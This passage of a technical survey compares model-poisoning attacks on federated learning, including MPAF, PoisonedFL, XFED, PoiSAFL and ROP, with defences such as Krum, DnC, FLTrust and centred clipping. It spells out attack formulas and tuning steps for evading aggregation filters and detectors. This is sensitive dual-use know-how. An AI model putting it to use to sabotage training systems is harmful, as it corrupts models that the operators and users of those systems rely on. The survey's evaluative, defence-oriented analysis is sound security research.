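Some optimised attacks did almost no damage. Under Krum, Min-Max had an impact of only 0.1 points on both MNIST and FEMNIST, while Min-Sum had impacts of 28.5 and 9.8 points. Min-Max limits a malicious update's distance from any honest update to the distance between the two honest updates that are furthest apart, but Krum selects updates that are close to many others. If a few honest clients are unusual, the limit becomes too loose and Krum rejects the malicious updates.

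Other attacks made the model more accurate. Under Krum on MNIST, a tailored attack in the direction of the reversed mean raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while one using the reversed sign lowered it by 24.1 points. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, *A Little Is Enough* raised accuracy under Krum from 62.1% to 77.9%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest that the small added noise acted as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely.

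There may be a simpler explanation. Each of these malicious updates is the honest mean plus a perturbation. Krum normally outputs a single client's update, which is much noisier than an average. If the perturbation is weak or harmless, an attacker whose update Krum selects gives the server something close to the average of all the honest updates, and the model trains better than it would have without the attack.

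Tailored attacks sometimes did less damage than attacks that were not tailored to the filter. On FEMNIST with the trimmed mean, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 29.7 points and the tailored attack by 24.3. Under Multi-Krum, when the attackers could not see the honest updates, the reductions were 79.5 and 57.1 points. These are averages of only three runs, but the second gap is probably too large to be chance. The tailored attack maximises how far the combined update moves in each round, which is only a rough guide to how much accuracy the model will have lost by the end of training.

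*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing filters, keeps this objective. Its optimised versions of *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation use it to choose the size of the push. One of its examples had 10 honest clients, 2 malicious ones and very uneven data, and the server combined the trimmed mean with clipping and nearest neighbour mixing. The trimmed mean coped well with the optimised version of *A Little Is Enough* but did worse under two other attacks. González and colleagues therefore recommend judging a filter by its accuracy under the most damaging of several attacks, though this score covers only the attacks included in the test.

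### When the server samples clients

In most of these experiments, every client took part in every round, as in cross-silo learning. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a server that picked 10 of the 50 clients each round. The tailored attack's impact fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points under the trimmed mean, from 40.9 to 20.3 under the median, and from 36.8 to 22.2 under Multi-Krum. On VGG11, a different image-recognition network, its impact under the trimmed mean fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points.

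They attribute this to rounds in which the server happens to pick few malicious clients, when the model can recover. If the server picks 10 of 50 clients at random and 10 of the 50 are malicious, a round contains two malicious clients on average, but about 35% of rounds contain one or none. Krum benefited least, with a fall from 43.6 to 34.0 points, probably because a single malicious update can be enough to control its output, and about 92% of rounds contain at least one.

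Sampling clients does not protect a model if the rounds are large and the attackers are numerous. In the FEMNIST tests, the server picked 60 of 3,400 clients per round, and the tailored attack still lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy from 86.6% to 7.8%. With a fifth of all clients malicious, a random round of 60 contains about 12 attackers, usually between 9 and 15, so rounds with hardly any attackers almost never occur. In a real system with 3,400 clients, an attacker would need to control 680 of them to reach that share.

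## Simulated attacks with little knowledge or over many rounds

To compute an attack by constrained optimisation, the attacker has to hijack real clients, use their data to work out what honest updates look like, and coordinate its clients in every round. Even then, it plans each round separately. Since 2022, researchers have designed attacks that drop one or more of these requirements, and some need only the models that the server sends out anyway.

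### Fake clients and a fixed bad model

An attacker can create fake clients instead of hijacking real ones, for example by running many copies of a phone emulator on one computer. Fake clients are cheaper, but they hold no real data to estimate honest updates from. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) presents an attack that doesn't need such an estimate.

The attacker chooses a bad model w′ with the same structure as the real one, such as a network with random parameters. It then tries to bring the final model w_T as close to w′ as possible:

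minimise ‖w_T − w′‖

In each round, every fake client that the server picks sends

v = λ(w′ − w)

where w is the current model and λ is a large number, by default a million. The attacker doesn't need to know the filter or any honest update, and it makes no attempt to hide. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes this as the simplest attack of its kind, at one end of a spectrum of cost and impact.

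Such enormous updates can still do harm under the trimmed mean, because the server drops honest values along with the fake ones. With 100 fake clients and 1,000 honest ones whose values follow a normal distribution, this shifts the output about 0.2σ towards w′ in every coordinate.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients and usually 100 fake ones, and told the server how many fakes there were. With a plain average, ten fakes reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. Under the trimmed mean, 100 fakes lowered accuracy on the Purchase shopping records by 32 points, and 250 fakes lowered it by 49. Two simpler attacks, which sent random noise or reversed the model's last change, lowered accuracy by at most 4 points.

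Another experiment combined the trimmed mean with norm clipping on Fashion-MNIST. The best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% for an unattacked model without clipping. A tighter clipping bound reduced the attack's effect but also shrank honest updates and made the model worse.

MPAF did similar damage whether the server picked every client or only 1% of them in each round, although Cao and Gong trained for up to a hundred times as many rounds to compensate for picking fewer clients. In the earlier CIFAR-10 tests, which had only 50 clients, sampling weakened attacks considerably.

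### Inventing the missing data

Other attackers who have no data make synthetic images instead. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents two versions of this data-free attack (DFA). One creates images on which the current model is as unsure as possible. The other trains a generator whose images steer the model towards a single class. The malicious clients then train on these images to produce their updates. On CIFAR-10, DFA often cut accuracy by more than half, despite the filters.

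Fabricated data are less useful for attacks that have to imitate honest updates closely. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, reconstructed handwritten digits from the models of 40 clean training rounds. A classifier trained on these digits had an error rate of only 10%. But when the attackers used the digits to compute the Fang attack against the median, the final model's error rate was 4.7%, the same as without an attack. The Fang attack raised the error rate to 8.4% when the attackers had access to every honest update.

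Attackers can also predict the next honest model from earlier ones. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the flexible model poisoning attack (FMPA), which uses this method. The attackers adjust the predicted model until its accuracy is low, while changing its parameters as little as possible. They don't need to know the filter or see honest updates. FMPA can also aim for a chosen loss of accuracy, such as one small enough to go unnoticed.

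### Pushes that cancel out

Cao and Gong suspected that pushes computed separately each round partly cancel out, which would also explain the Fang attack's weak results against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10. Xie, Fang and Gong measured how often the pushes change direction. In their test on MNIST, the server used the trimmed mean and the attackers saw every honest update. During roughly the first 1,000 rounds, the Fang attack reversed its push on about 10% of the parameters from one round to the next, and the model's error rate was high. Later the share rose above 40%, close to the 50% that random pushes would give, and the model recovered.

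A simple calculation suggests how much this matters. Suppose that the attackers push a parameter by 1 unit in each of 1,000 rounds. If they never reverse direction, the pushes add up to 1,000. If each push has a 10% chance of reversing the one before, the total is typically about 95, and with a 40% chance it is about 39. (Honest clients also push back as the model gets worse, so a real parameter wouldn't move this far.)

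MPAF reversed more than 35% of its pushes throughout training, even though its target model w′ never changes. This is probably because MPAF pushes each parameter towards its value in w′, so the push changes direction whenever the parameter overshoots that value.

Xie, Fang and Gong attribute the weakness of earlier attacks to this cancelling, but it doesn't explain all of their results. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* pushes every parameter upwards in every round, yet it raised the error rate on MNIST under the trimmed mean only from 2.1% to 2.8%. Its pushes were smaller than they could have been. If honest values are normally distributed, the attack would shift the trimmed mean by about 0.19σ per round in this set-up, while the largest possible shift is about 0.35σ. A consistent direction therefore seems to help only if the push is also strong enough.

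### One direction for thousands of rounds

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie, Fang and Gong built on this observation, plans for the whole of training. The attackers choose a random direction for each parameter, up or down, and try to move the model as far as possible in those directions:

maximise ‖w_T − w₀‖, subject to sign(w_T − w₀) = s

Here w₀ is the initial model and s is a list of d random signs. The attackers don't need to find a particularly harmful direction, because a model that moves far enough in a random direction does little better than guessing. Results were similar for six different choices of s.

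The attackers cannot solve this problem exactly, since they don't know the honest updates of future rounds. They approximate it by pushing in the direction s in every round. All the fake clients in a round send the same update, whose value for parameter j is

vⱼ = c · ‖Δ‖ · aⱼ · sⱼ

The vector Δ is the model's change in the previous round, which the attackers can calculate from the models they receive. They set the other parts as follows:

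1. They draw the signs sⱼ once, before the attack begins, and never change them.
2. To find the relative sizes aⱼ, they take Δ and subtract their own last update, scaled to the same length. What remains is a rough estimate of the honest updates. Parameters that honest clients change a lot therefore get a bigger push, which makes the malicious updates look more normal.
3. The strength c starts at 8. The attackers look back over 50 rounds and count how many parameters moved in the direction s. If the filter had removed every malicious update, about half would match by chance. Unless the count is significantly higher than that, they multiply c by 0.7, but never let it fall below 0.5.

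The test in step 3 is so sensitive that, in a model with a million parameters, a match of 50.12% is significant at the 1% level that Xie, Fang and Gong use. The attackers therefore weaken their updates only when the filter stops nearly all of their influence, and they don't need to know which filter it is.

### Results with 240 fake clients

The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. Xie, Fang and Gong call this 20% fake clients because they divide by the number of genuine clients, but fake clients made up a sixth of the total. The server picked a tenth of all clients in each round and trained for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds.

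The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90%. The third column gives the highest error rate among seven other attacks. Five of those attacks had access to all the honest updates, while PoisonedFL had access only to the global models. FLTrust and FLAME are newer filters. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset, and FLAME groups clients by the direction of their models and drops suspicious groups.

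| Filter | No attack | Strongest other attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| Norm bounding | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 46.5% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 43.3% | 80.1% |

Across five datasets and eight filters, PoisonedFL did more damage than every other attack in 32 of 40 cases. Its weakest result was on Purchase under FLAME, where the error rate rose from 12% to 28%. On CIFAR-10, 60 fake clients were enough to defeat every filter except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

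When Xie, Fang and Gong replaced the adjusted strength with a fixed, very large one, the attack worked about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding. It worked much worse against Multi-Krum, because that filter removes whole updates that are too long. With the adjustment, about a third of the malicious updates got past Multi-Krum on the Purchase dataset.

PoisonedFL also defeated FLDetector, even though FLDetector keeps a record of what each client sent and the proof about rules without memory suggests that such records should help. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, and PoisonedFL's are unusually consistent. Xie, Fang and Gong also tested a detector that looks for clients whose updates never change sign. It caught the fake clients until the attackers began reversing about 8% of their signs at random, with tiny values in those coordinates.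 The detector then found none of them, and the model was again no better than guessing.

### Attackers who never communicate

Fake clients may fail a server's identity checks, and hijacked devices that exchange messages may attract attention. *XFED* compares older attacks and introduces one in which the malware on each hijacked device works alone, with access only to that device's data and the global models it receives.

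Each malicious client first trains normally. In the paper's notation, the result φ is the client's whole trained model, not just the change. The client then sends

φ − μ · φ/‖φ‖

This version of the attack shrinks all the parameters towards zero by the same proportion. The client wants μ to be as large as possible without making its model an outlier. Since it cannot see how much honest models differ, it uses the global model's recent changes as a guide. For each parameter, it takes the median of the last eight changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. It then sets μ to the length of the resulting vector.

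The malicious clients don't have to communicate with each other. They all start from nearly the same model, so shrinking it produces updates that point in nearly the same direction. MPAF could also work without communication if the malware included a copy of w′.

In a test on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the attack had very different effects on different filters:

| Filter | Attack impact |
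|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 points |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 points |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 points |
| FLTrust | 7.4 points |
| FLAME | 79.2 points |
| SignGuard | 81.2 points |

The filters from 2017 and 2018 held up much better than the newer FLAME and SignGuard. *XFED* attributes this to newer defences looking for outliers, and says its malicious models are not outliers. The formula suggests a more specific reason. FLAME compares the directions of models, and SignGuard compares their shares of positive and negative values. Shrinking a model by a constant factor changes neither, so a filter that applies these tests to whole models would probably detect nothing unusual.

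A larger test on Purchase had 10,000 clients, of which the server picked 1% in each of 500 rounds. The attack lowered accuracy by 61 points under the trimmed mean and 71 under FLAME, but only 3 under FLTrust. The test is less realistic than it looks because *XFED* assumes that the server sends every global model to every client, which the attack needs because a client calculates μ by comparing consecutive models. If the server sent models only to the clients it picked, each client would see about five of the 500.

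### Servers that do not wait

All the attacks above assume that the server waits for every client it has picked. In semi-asynchronous federated learning, the server instead checks in at regular intervals and combines whatever models have arrived. A slow client may then send a model trained from a global model several rounds old, so honest models differ more from one another. In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that hides among the outdated models.

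The attackers want the combined model to classify as few examples correctly as possible. They let the oldest honest models define what the server will tolerate. As an example of such a model, they use w_old, which one of their own fast clients trained several rounds earlier. If v is now a whole malicious model and L is the loss, the constraints are

L(v) ≤ 2.5 · L(w_old)

‖v − w‖ ≤ 0.8 · ‖w_old − w‖

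The first constraint is for filters that test each model on clean data, and the second is for filters that measure distance. A third kind of filter rejects models whose predictions are too uncertain, as a random model's would be. The attackers get past it by training v on real data instead of setting its parameters directly.

Three modules produce an approximate solution:

1. Anti-training creates a "seed" model. The attackers reverse the usual training objective, so that the model learns to give wrong answers.
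2. Distillation trains each malicious model partly to give the right answers and partly to copy the seed model's outputs. It continues until the loss is low enough to meet the first constraint, or until it reaches a limit of 15 passes.
3. Scaling multiplies the model's parameters by a constant to meet the second constraint. If that isn't possible, the attackers go back to distillation.

Pang and colleagues simulated 60 clients, 12 of them malicious. On Fashion-MNIST with IID data, PoiSAFL lowered accuracy by 58.8 points under the median and 36.2 under the trimmed mean, while the strongest of six older attacks lowered it by 7.1 and 11.8. Under a filter that removes models with a high loss, PoiSAFL lowered accuracy by 47.8 points and the older attacks by less than 1. PoiSAFL without distillation also had almost no effect under this filter.

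Attackers who know the type of filter can skip the modules they don't need. This raised the impact under norm clipping from 12.7 to 69.3 points.

PoiSAFL did less damage than some older attacks when the defense was FLARE, a filter that compares activations in the models' second-to-last layer. On CIFAR-10, PoiSAFL lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, while simple label flipping lowered it by 44.6. PoiSAFL limits only the total distance between models, so it does not control how much that layer differs.

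The comparison with older attacks also somewhat favors PoiSAFL. Its malicious clients send a model in every round, while honest clients take between one and six rounds to finish. If equally many clients work at each speed, the 12 malicious clients supply about 38% of the models in a typical round, although they are 20% of the clients. The malicious clients in the older attacks kept their normal speeds, so they had less influence. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that sending models this often accounts for part of their attack's strength, and suggest limiting how often each client may contribute.

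### What each attacker needs

None of these attackers has to see honest updates or know the filter, but their other requirements differ.

| Attack | Real data needed | What the attacker must know | What it must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAF | No | The current global model | Fake clients |
| DFA | No | The current global model | Fake or hijacked clients |
| FMPA | Yes | Past global models | Hijacked clients |
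| PoisonedFL | No | Current and past global models | Fake clients that share the models they receive |
| XFED | Yes | Current and past global models | Hijacked clients, with no contact between them |
| PoiSAFL | Yes | Current and past global models, and how outdated clients' models can be | Hijacked clients, preferably including a fast one, and enough computing power to outpace honest clients |

An attack that needs little knowledge can still need many clients. PoisonedFL's main results use one fake client for every five genuine ones, and XFED and PoiSAFL made 20% of the clients malicious. In a system with a million genuine phones, PoisonedFL's ratio would mean 200,000 fake ones. The re-tests at realistic scale address whether an attacker could add that many.

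### A second group's results

The figures above for DFA, FMPA, XFED and PoiSAFL come from the groups that designed those attacks. Other researchers have repeated MPAF and PoisonedFL. Xie, Fang and Gong tested MPAF, though Gong had helped design it. *XFED*, from a separate group, tested both attacks, and its results only partly agree with the earlier ones.

The table compares attack impacts on Purchase, in percentage points. The *XFED* figures are from its test with 10,000 clients.

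| Filter | MPAF, tested by Xie, Fang and Gong | MPAF, tested in *XFED* | PoisonedFL, tested by Xie, Fang and Gong | PoisonedFL, tested in *XFED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.5 | 72.2 | 90.7 | 72.1 |
| Median | 20.6 | 22.8 | 53.8 | 43.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.7 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 62.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 45.2 | 62.5 | 41.4 |
| FLTrust | 2.0 | 4.8 | 45.8 | 3.6 |
| FLAME | −0.3 | 4.1 | 15.8 | 4.4 |

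Both groups found that PoisonedFL does serious damage under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. But in the *XFED* test, it had almost no effect against FLTrust and FLAME. The two sets of results differed even more on MNIST, where PoisonedFL lowered accuracy under the median by 82 points in the original experiments but by only 8 in *XFED*'s test with 100 clients.

*XFED* attributes PoisonedFL's weaker results to its sensitivity to parameter settings and its trouble in cross-silo learning. The length of training may also matter. The original experiments ran for at least 6,000 rounds, but *XFED* trained for only 500 rounds on Purchase and 275 on MNIST, which left less time for small changes to the model to add up. Neither group tested whether this explains the difference.

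MPAF's success against Multi-Krum in the *XFED* test is surprising, since its updates are enormous and should be easy to reject. Random sampling may explain it. If a fifth of the clients are fake and the server picks 100, a round contains 20 fakes on average, but about 44% of rounds contain more. In those rounds, a filter set to remove 20 updates would let at least one fake through, and a single enormous update can ruin the model. In *XFED*'s smaller Purchase test, where all 100 clients took part in every round and the number of fakes never varied, MPAF lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points under Multi-Krum.

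## Simulated defences facing attackers who know them

By 2021, attackers who knew which of the 2017 and 2018 filters a server used could usually defeat it. Researchers then developed defences that use more information than the values of one round's updates and the distances between them. Some look for a direction that the malicious updates have in common. Others test updates on data the server trusts, or compare them with updates from earlier rounds. Nearly all of these defences do well against attacks that were published before them, so the informative test is an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the specific defence being tested.

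### A direction that malicious updates share

Min-Max can push a large model a long way because distance filters ignore direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence against this in the same paper, called divide-and-conquer (DnC). In each round, the server does the following:

1. It picks some of the d coordinates at random and ignores the rest. The experiments used 10,000 coordinates.
2. It subtracts the average of all the updates, μ, from each update.
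3. It finds v, the direction in which the results vary most.
4. It gives each update the score ⟨uᵢ − μ, v⟩², the squared distance from the average along v.
5. It discards the updates with the highest scores, usually as many as it expects attackers, and averages the others.

Using a random subset of coordinates saves time, since finding v across a million coordinates would take far too much computation. A server can also repeat the procedure with other random coordinates and average only the updates that pass the filter every time, but the experiments ran it once.

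To see why this catches a large push, suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious and honest updates vary independently by σ in each of a million coordinates. Min-Max then allows a push of about 1,000σ. If the push is equally strong in every coordinate, 100σ of it falls within the 10,000 sampled coordinates. The attackers pull the average 20σ towards themselves, so they are 80σ from it and the honest clients are 20σ from it on the other side. The scores are squared distances, about 400σ² for honest clients and 6,400σ² for malicious ones, so the server discards exactly the ten attackers.

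A push below about 380σ can escape detection in this example because, with only 50 clients, chance differences between honest updates also create directions of large variance. v is then a direction of honest noise, and the malicious updates lie very close to the average along it, so the server keeps all ten attackers and discards ten honest clients. The output moves by a quarter of the push, or up to 95σ, compared with about 370σ under Multi-Krum.

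Shejwalkar and Houmansadr prove a lemma about the distributions that updates come from. If the malicious share is ε and neither the honest nor the malicious distribution has a variance above σ² in any direction, the method can mostly separate the two groups once the squared distance between their means reaches 6σ²/ε. With a fifth of the clients malicious, that is a distance of only 5.5σ. But 50 clients are far too few to estimate these distributions in 10,000 dimensions, and the limit in the example is 38σ within the sampled coordinates.

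The adaptive attack assumes attackers who see every honest update and know everything about DnC except which coordinates it will sample. They search for the largest push at which DnC still keeps all the malicious updates. The table gives attack impacts in percentage points with 20% malicious clients and IID data. For comparison, it includes the older filter that kept accuracy highest under the strongest attack against it.

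| Task | Accuracy without attack | Best older filter, strongest attack | DnC, strongest existing attack | DnC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6% | 36.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 32.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 92.0% | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

On CIFAR-10, this is a large improvement, even against attackers who knew the defence. When the server sampled 10 of the 50 clients in each round, the adaptive attack's impact with AlexNet fell further, to 3.4 points. Like the tailored attack on Multi-Krum, the adaptive attack may not be the strongest possible, because it requires every malicious update to be accepted.

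DnC does much worse on non-IID data. In FEMNIST, the direction of greatest variance may separate people with different handwriting. When the attackers could see the honest updates, Min-Sum lowered DnC's accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%, while the trimmed mean's accuracy never fell below 57% under any attack in the same tests. When the attackers had only their own data, DnC's lowest accuracy was 73.9% and the trimmed mean's was 61.5%. Whether DnC is a good choice for such data therefore depends on whether attackers can see other clients' updates, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider unlikely in practice.

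Resampling, an early version of bucketing, was also tried as a way to make the data look more uniform, but it helped the attackers. Even without access to honest updates, they could then lower accuracy by 79.1 points instead of 12.7.

### Trusted data on the server

Fang and colleagues proposed a defence alongside their attacks, in which the server uses a small clean dataset to measure how each update affects the model. For each client, the server runs an ordinary filter twice, once with the client's update and once without it. It applies each result to the model, compares the two resulting models' error and loss on the clean data, and rejects the clients whose updates seem to do the most harm.

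Shejwalkar and Houmansadr broke this defence with a very crude attack, in which every malicious client adds an enormous vector to the honest average. If the ordinary filter is Multi-Krum, it easily removes all of these updates, so the result is clean whether or not any one of them is present. Each malicious update therefore looks harmless on its own, and malicious clients end up with nearly the same scores as honest ones. The server then keeps some of the enormous updates, which ruin the model.

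With the trimmed mean as the ordinary filter, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 56.3 points, to 10.5%. An attack tailored to the trimmed mean alone lowered it by 45.8 points, so the extra check increased the damage. This result depends on the server averaging the updates from the clients it kept, because enormous updates ruin an average. A server that applied the trimmed mean again to those clients would probably have dropped the enormous updates.

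*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2021) uses clean data differently. The server trains on its own examples to produce a reference update u₀, and gives each client the weight

max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It also rescales every update to the length of u₀ before taking the weighted average. Sending a longer update therefore gains an attacker nothing, and an update more than 90° away from the reference counts for nothing. Cao, Fang and colleagues reported that FLTrust withstood adaptive attacks with 40% to 60% malicious clients, using fewer than 100 trusted examples.

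Later results are mixed, since PoisonedFL defeated FLTrust in its designers' experiments but did little damage in the *XFED* tests.

A rough calculation suggests one way to get past the defence. If each honest update consists of a shared part and random noise three times as long, and the reference update is equally noisy, the cosine between an honest update and the reference is only about 0.1. Attackers who can estimate the honest average have a vector without most of that noise. If they add a push of equal length at right angles to it, their cosine is about 0.22, so each attacker counts more than twice as much as an honest client.

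Non-IID data make the reference even less reliable, because honest updates then differ more from it. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) left reference-based defences out of its comparison for this reason. Özfatura and colleagues point out that privacy may also prevent the server from holding the clean data the reference requires, and privacy is usually why an operator chose federated learning.

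Huang and colleagues designed another defence, REFD, to stop their own data-free attack. The server runs each client's model on reference data and removes models that favour certain classes or make low-confidence predictions. This check is suited to stopping an attack that relies on fabricated images, but attackers with real data could train a malicious model to make confident predictions, as they do in PoiSAFL.

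Yue and colleagues' hybrid defence runs six filters in each round and keeps the result with the lowest loss on 100 trusted, clean examples. They tested it with 30 clients and mostly non-IID data. No single filter was best against every attack, and each failed severely in at least one test, but the hybrid defence avoided such failures. On CIFAR-10 it took 1.2 seconds, four times as long as Krum. With only ten clean examples, it sometimes did worse than picking a filter at random.

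They then attacked their own defence with Trapsetter, which steers training towards a model that is close to the one it would otherwise have reached but performs badly. Trapsetter reduced accuracy by 8–10% more than the other attacks they tried, and they conclude that operators should not regard existing defences as secure.

### Clipping around the previous round's result

A server without clean data still has its own history. In centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced together with client momentum, the server treats the previous round's combined update as a reference point r. If client i sends the momentum vector vᵢ, the server replaces it with

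r + min(1, τ/‖vᵢ − r‖) · (vᵢ − r)

and averages the results. Vectors within a distance τ of r stay as they are, and the server pulls the others in to that distance. No client is excluded, which helps honest clients with unusual data, but none can move the average more than τ/n away from r.

Özfatura and colleagues argue that centred clipping's success against *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation gave a false sense of security, because both attacks start from the current honest average while the server clips around a reference point r. Suppose the honest average lies 3 units from r and the attackers add a push of 1 unit at right angles. Their vector is then about 3.2 units from r. If the clipping radius τ is 1, the server shortens that distance to 1 unit, which leaves only 0.32 units of the push. The rest of the clipped vector points from r towards the honest average, so it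 helps the honest clients.

Attackers can avoid this by starting from r, which they can work out from the model's last change and the learning rate. They can then use the whole distance τ for their push. Clipping doesn't restrict the direction either, since it depends only on length. The attack that Özfatura and colleagues built on this is called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP):

1. The attackers take a vector of ones and remove the part of it that is parallel to a target, which is mostly r with a little of the current honest average mixed in.
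2. They scale the remainder, which is at right angles to the target, to a chosen length.
3. They add it to r and send the result.

Momentum helps the attackers because it makes r change slowly, so the push at right angles to r also keeps nearly the same direction and accumulates. Özfatura and colleagues showed how much this consistency matters when they tested *A Little Is Enough* against the trimmed mean. The model trained normally when the attackers reversed the sign of their push every round.

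The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with IID data, strong momentum (β = 0.99) and 5 malicious clients among 25.

| Filter | *A Little Is Enough* | Inner product manipulation | ROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 84.6% | 85.8% | 48.9% |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | 80.1% | 74.6% | 64.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.9% | 83.9% | 65.9% |
| Geometric median | 72.3% | 67.9% | 52.6% |

Centred clipping with τ = 1 was the best of these filters against the two older attacks and the worst against ROP. The attackers in these tests knew all the honest updates, but a version of the attack that used only r as its target was also quite effective.

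The defence held when there were few attackers. Accuracy under ROP was 85.1% with one malicious client among 25 and 79.6% with two. Without momentum, a single attacker reduced accuracy to 60.4%, so momentum still protects the model more than it helps the attackers.

Özfatura and colleagues also suggest sequential centred clipping, a repair that makes the reference point hard to predict. The server sorts clients by how closely their vectors agree with r and divides them into clusters. It then forms small groups with one random member from each cluster, clips the groups' averages one after another, and moves the reference point each time. With moderate momentum, accuracy under ROP and the older attacks was close to normal. However, none of these attacks was designed for the repaired version, and the original had also withstood attacks designed for other filters.

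### A fixed bound around zero

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) also report breaking centred clipping in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*. Their version clips each update around zero instead of the previous result, which makes it a form of norm bounding. The attackers take an honest update and add a perturbation with the opposite signs, made as large as the bound permits. With τ = 10 and 10% malicious clients, this reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66% to 11%.

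The bound makes a large difference on an easier task. This table gives the lowest accuracy across the attacks tested when 20% of clients are malicious.

| Bound τ | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 73% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% | 40% | 9% |
| 10 | 84% | 9% | 66% | 9% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a bound of 1 did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack, and it limited the loss under attack to 11 points. On CIFAR-10, no bound worked. The tightest one stopped the model from learning, and the others let attackers reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

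Staying within the bound also worked poorly for the attackers. With τ = 1 on CIFAR-10, updates that just avoided clipping left accuracy at 32%, while much larger ones left it at about 10%. This is probably because an update of length 1 still contains much of the honest update it started from. A much larger one consists almost entirely of the attackers' push, and clipping shortens it without changing its direction.

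### Three defences that stopped an untargeted attack

Yang and colleagues found that an untargeted attack based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 framework failed completely against three other defences, FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector.

FLAME was designed to defend against backdoors. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates and looks for a dense group containing more than half of the clients. It drops the updates outside that group, clips the rest to the median length, averages them and adds a little random noise. An attacker therefore has to match the majority's direction and gains little from sending a long update.

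In MDAM, clients send momentum vectors to the server. The server finds the set of n − m vectors whose two most distant members are as close as possible, then averages that set. There are about ten billion ways to choose 40 clients out of 50, so trying every set would be slow.

FLDetector (2022) keeps a record of each client. An honest client's update should change in a predictable way as the model changes, so the server predicts it from the previous one:

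predicted uᵢ = previous uᵢ + H(w − w_previous)

The server predicts each client's update using an estimate, based on the global model's history, of how gradients respond to changes in the parameters. It measures how far each client's update is from the prediction and averages this error over several rounds. If the average errors fall into distinct clusters, the server splits the clients into two groups and removes the group with the larger errors. The method requires the same clients to take part repeatedly, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

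The finding about the untargeted attack is less well supported than the rest of the study, because Yang and colleagues report it in one sentence of a footnote, without accuracy figures. Their main experiments on these three defences use backdoors, which leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. With 20% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, the best backdoor worked on 96% of images with the trigger under FLAME, 99% under MDAM and 100% under FLDetector, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% or 93%.

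Malicious updates can therefore get past all three defences. The untargeted attack may have failed because updates that pass do little general damage, or because the attackers had not yet found updates that both pass and do such damage. PoisonedFL succeeded against FLAME and FLDetector in its designers' tests, which supports the second explanation for those two defences.

MDAM has the better record. On Fashion-MNIST, even backdoors tailored to it worked on only 1% of triggered images when 5% or 10% of the clients were malicious. The defence failed somewhere between 10% and 20% malicious clients. But on CIFAR-10, a backdoor worked on two out of three triggered images with only 10% malicious clients.

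### Rankings that change when attackers adapt

A defence can do very well in tests against older attacks and still be worse than the filter it replaces. The clearest evidence comes from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments with AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The table compares the attack impact of the stronger of two older attacks, Fang and *A Little Is Enough*, with that of the strongest attack they tested. One of the defences in the table is adaptive federated averaging, which drops updates whose direction differs unusually from a weighted average and gives less weight to clients whose updates it has dropped before.

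| Defence | Stronger of the two older attacks | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 22.8 | 45.8 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 7.0 | 47.0 |
| Rejection by error and loss | 8.9 | 56.3 |
| DnC | 3.2 | 6.1 |

Under the older attacks, accuracy falls less than half as much with rejection by error and loss as with the trimmed mean, and less than a third as much with adaptive federated averaging. Under tailored attacks, both defences do worse than the trimmed mean. Only DnC ranks the same under both kinds of attack.

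Tests with older attacks are still useful because they show what happens when an attacker copies published code without studying the server, which is probably easier than designing a new attack. A defence that fails these tests needs no further testing, and some recent defences do fail. Yue and colleagues found that centred clipping, DnC and SignGuard sometimes did worse than the median or the trimmed mean against inner product manipulation, an attack from 2019.

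Simulated attacks can't set an upper limit on the damage, since the next attack may do more. Similarly, a failed adaptive attack doesn't show that a defence would withstand a better one, especially when the defence's designers also designed the attack and had reason to stop early. Comparisons between old and new defences are also uneven, because dozens of researchers have tried to break Krum and the trimmed mean, while a new defence may have been tested only by its designers.

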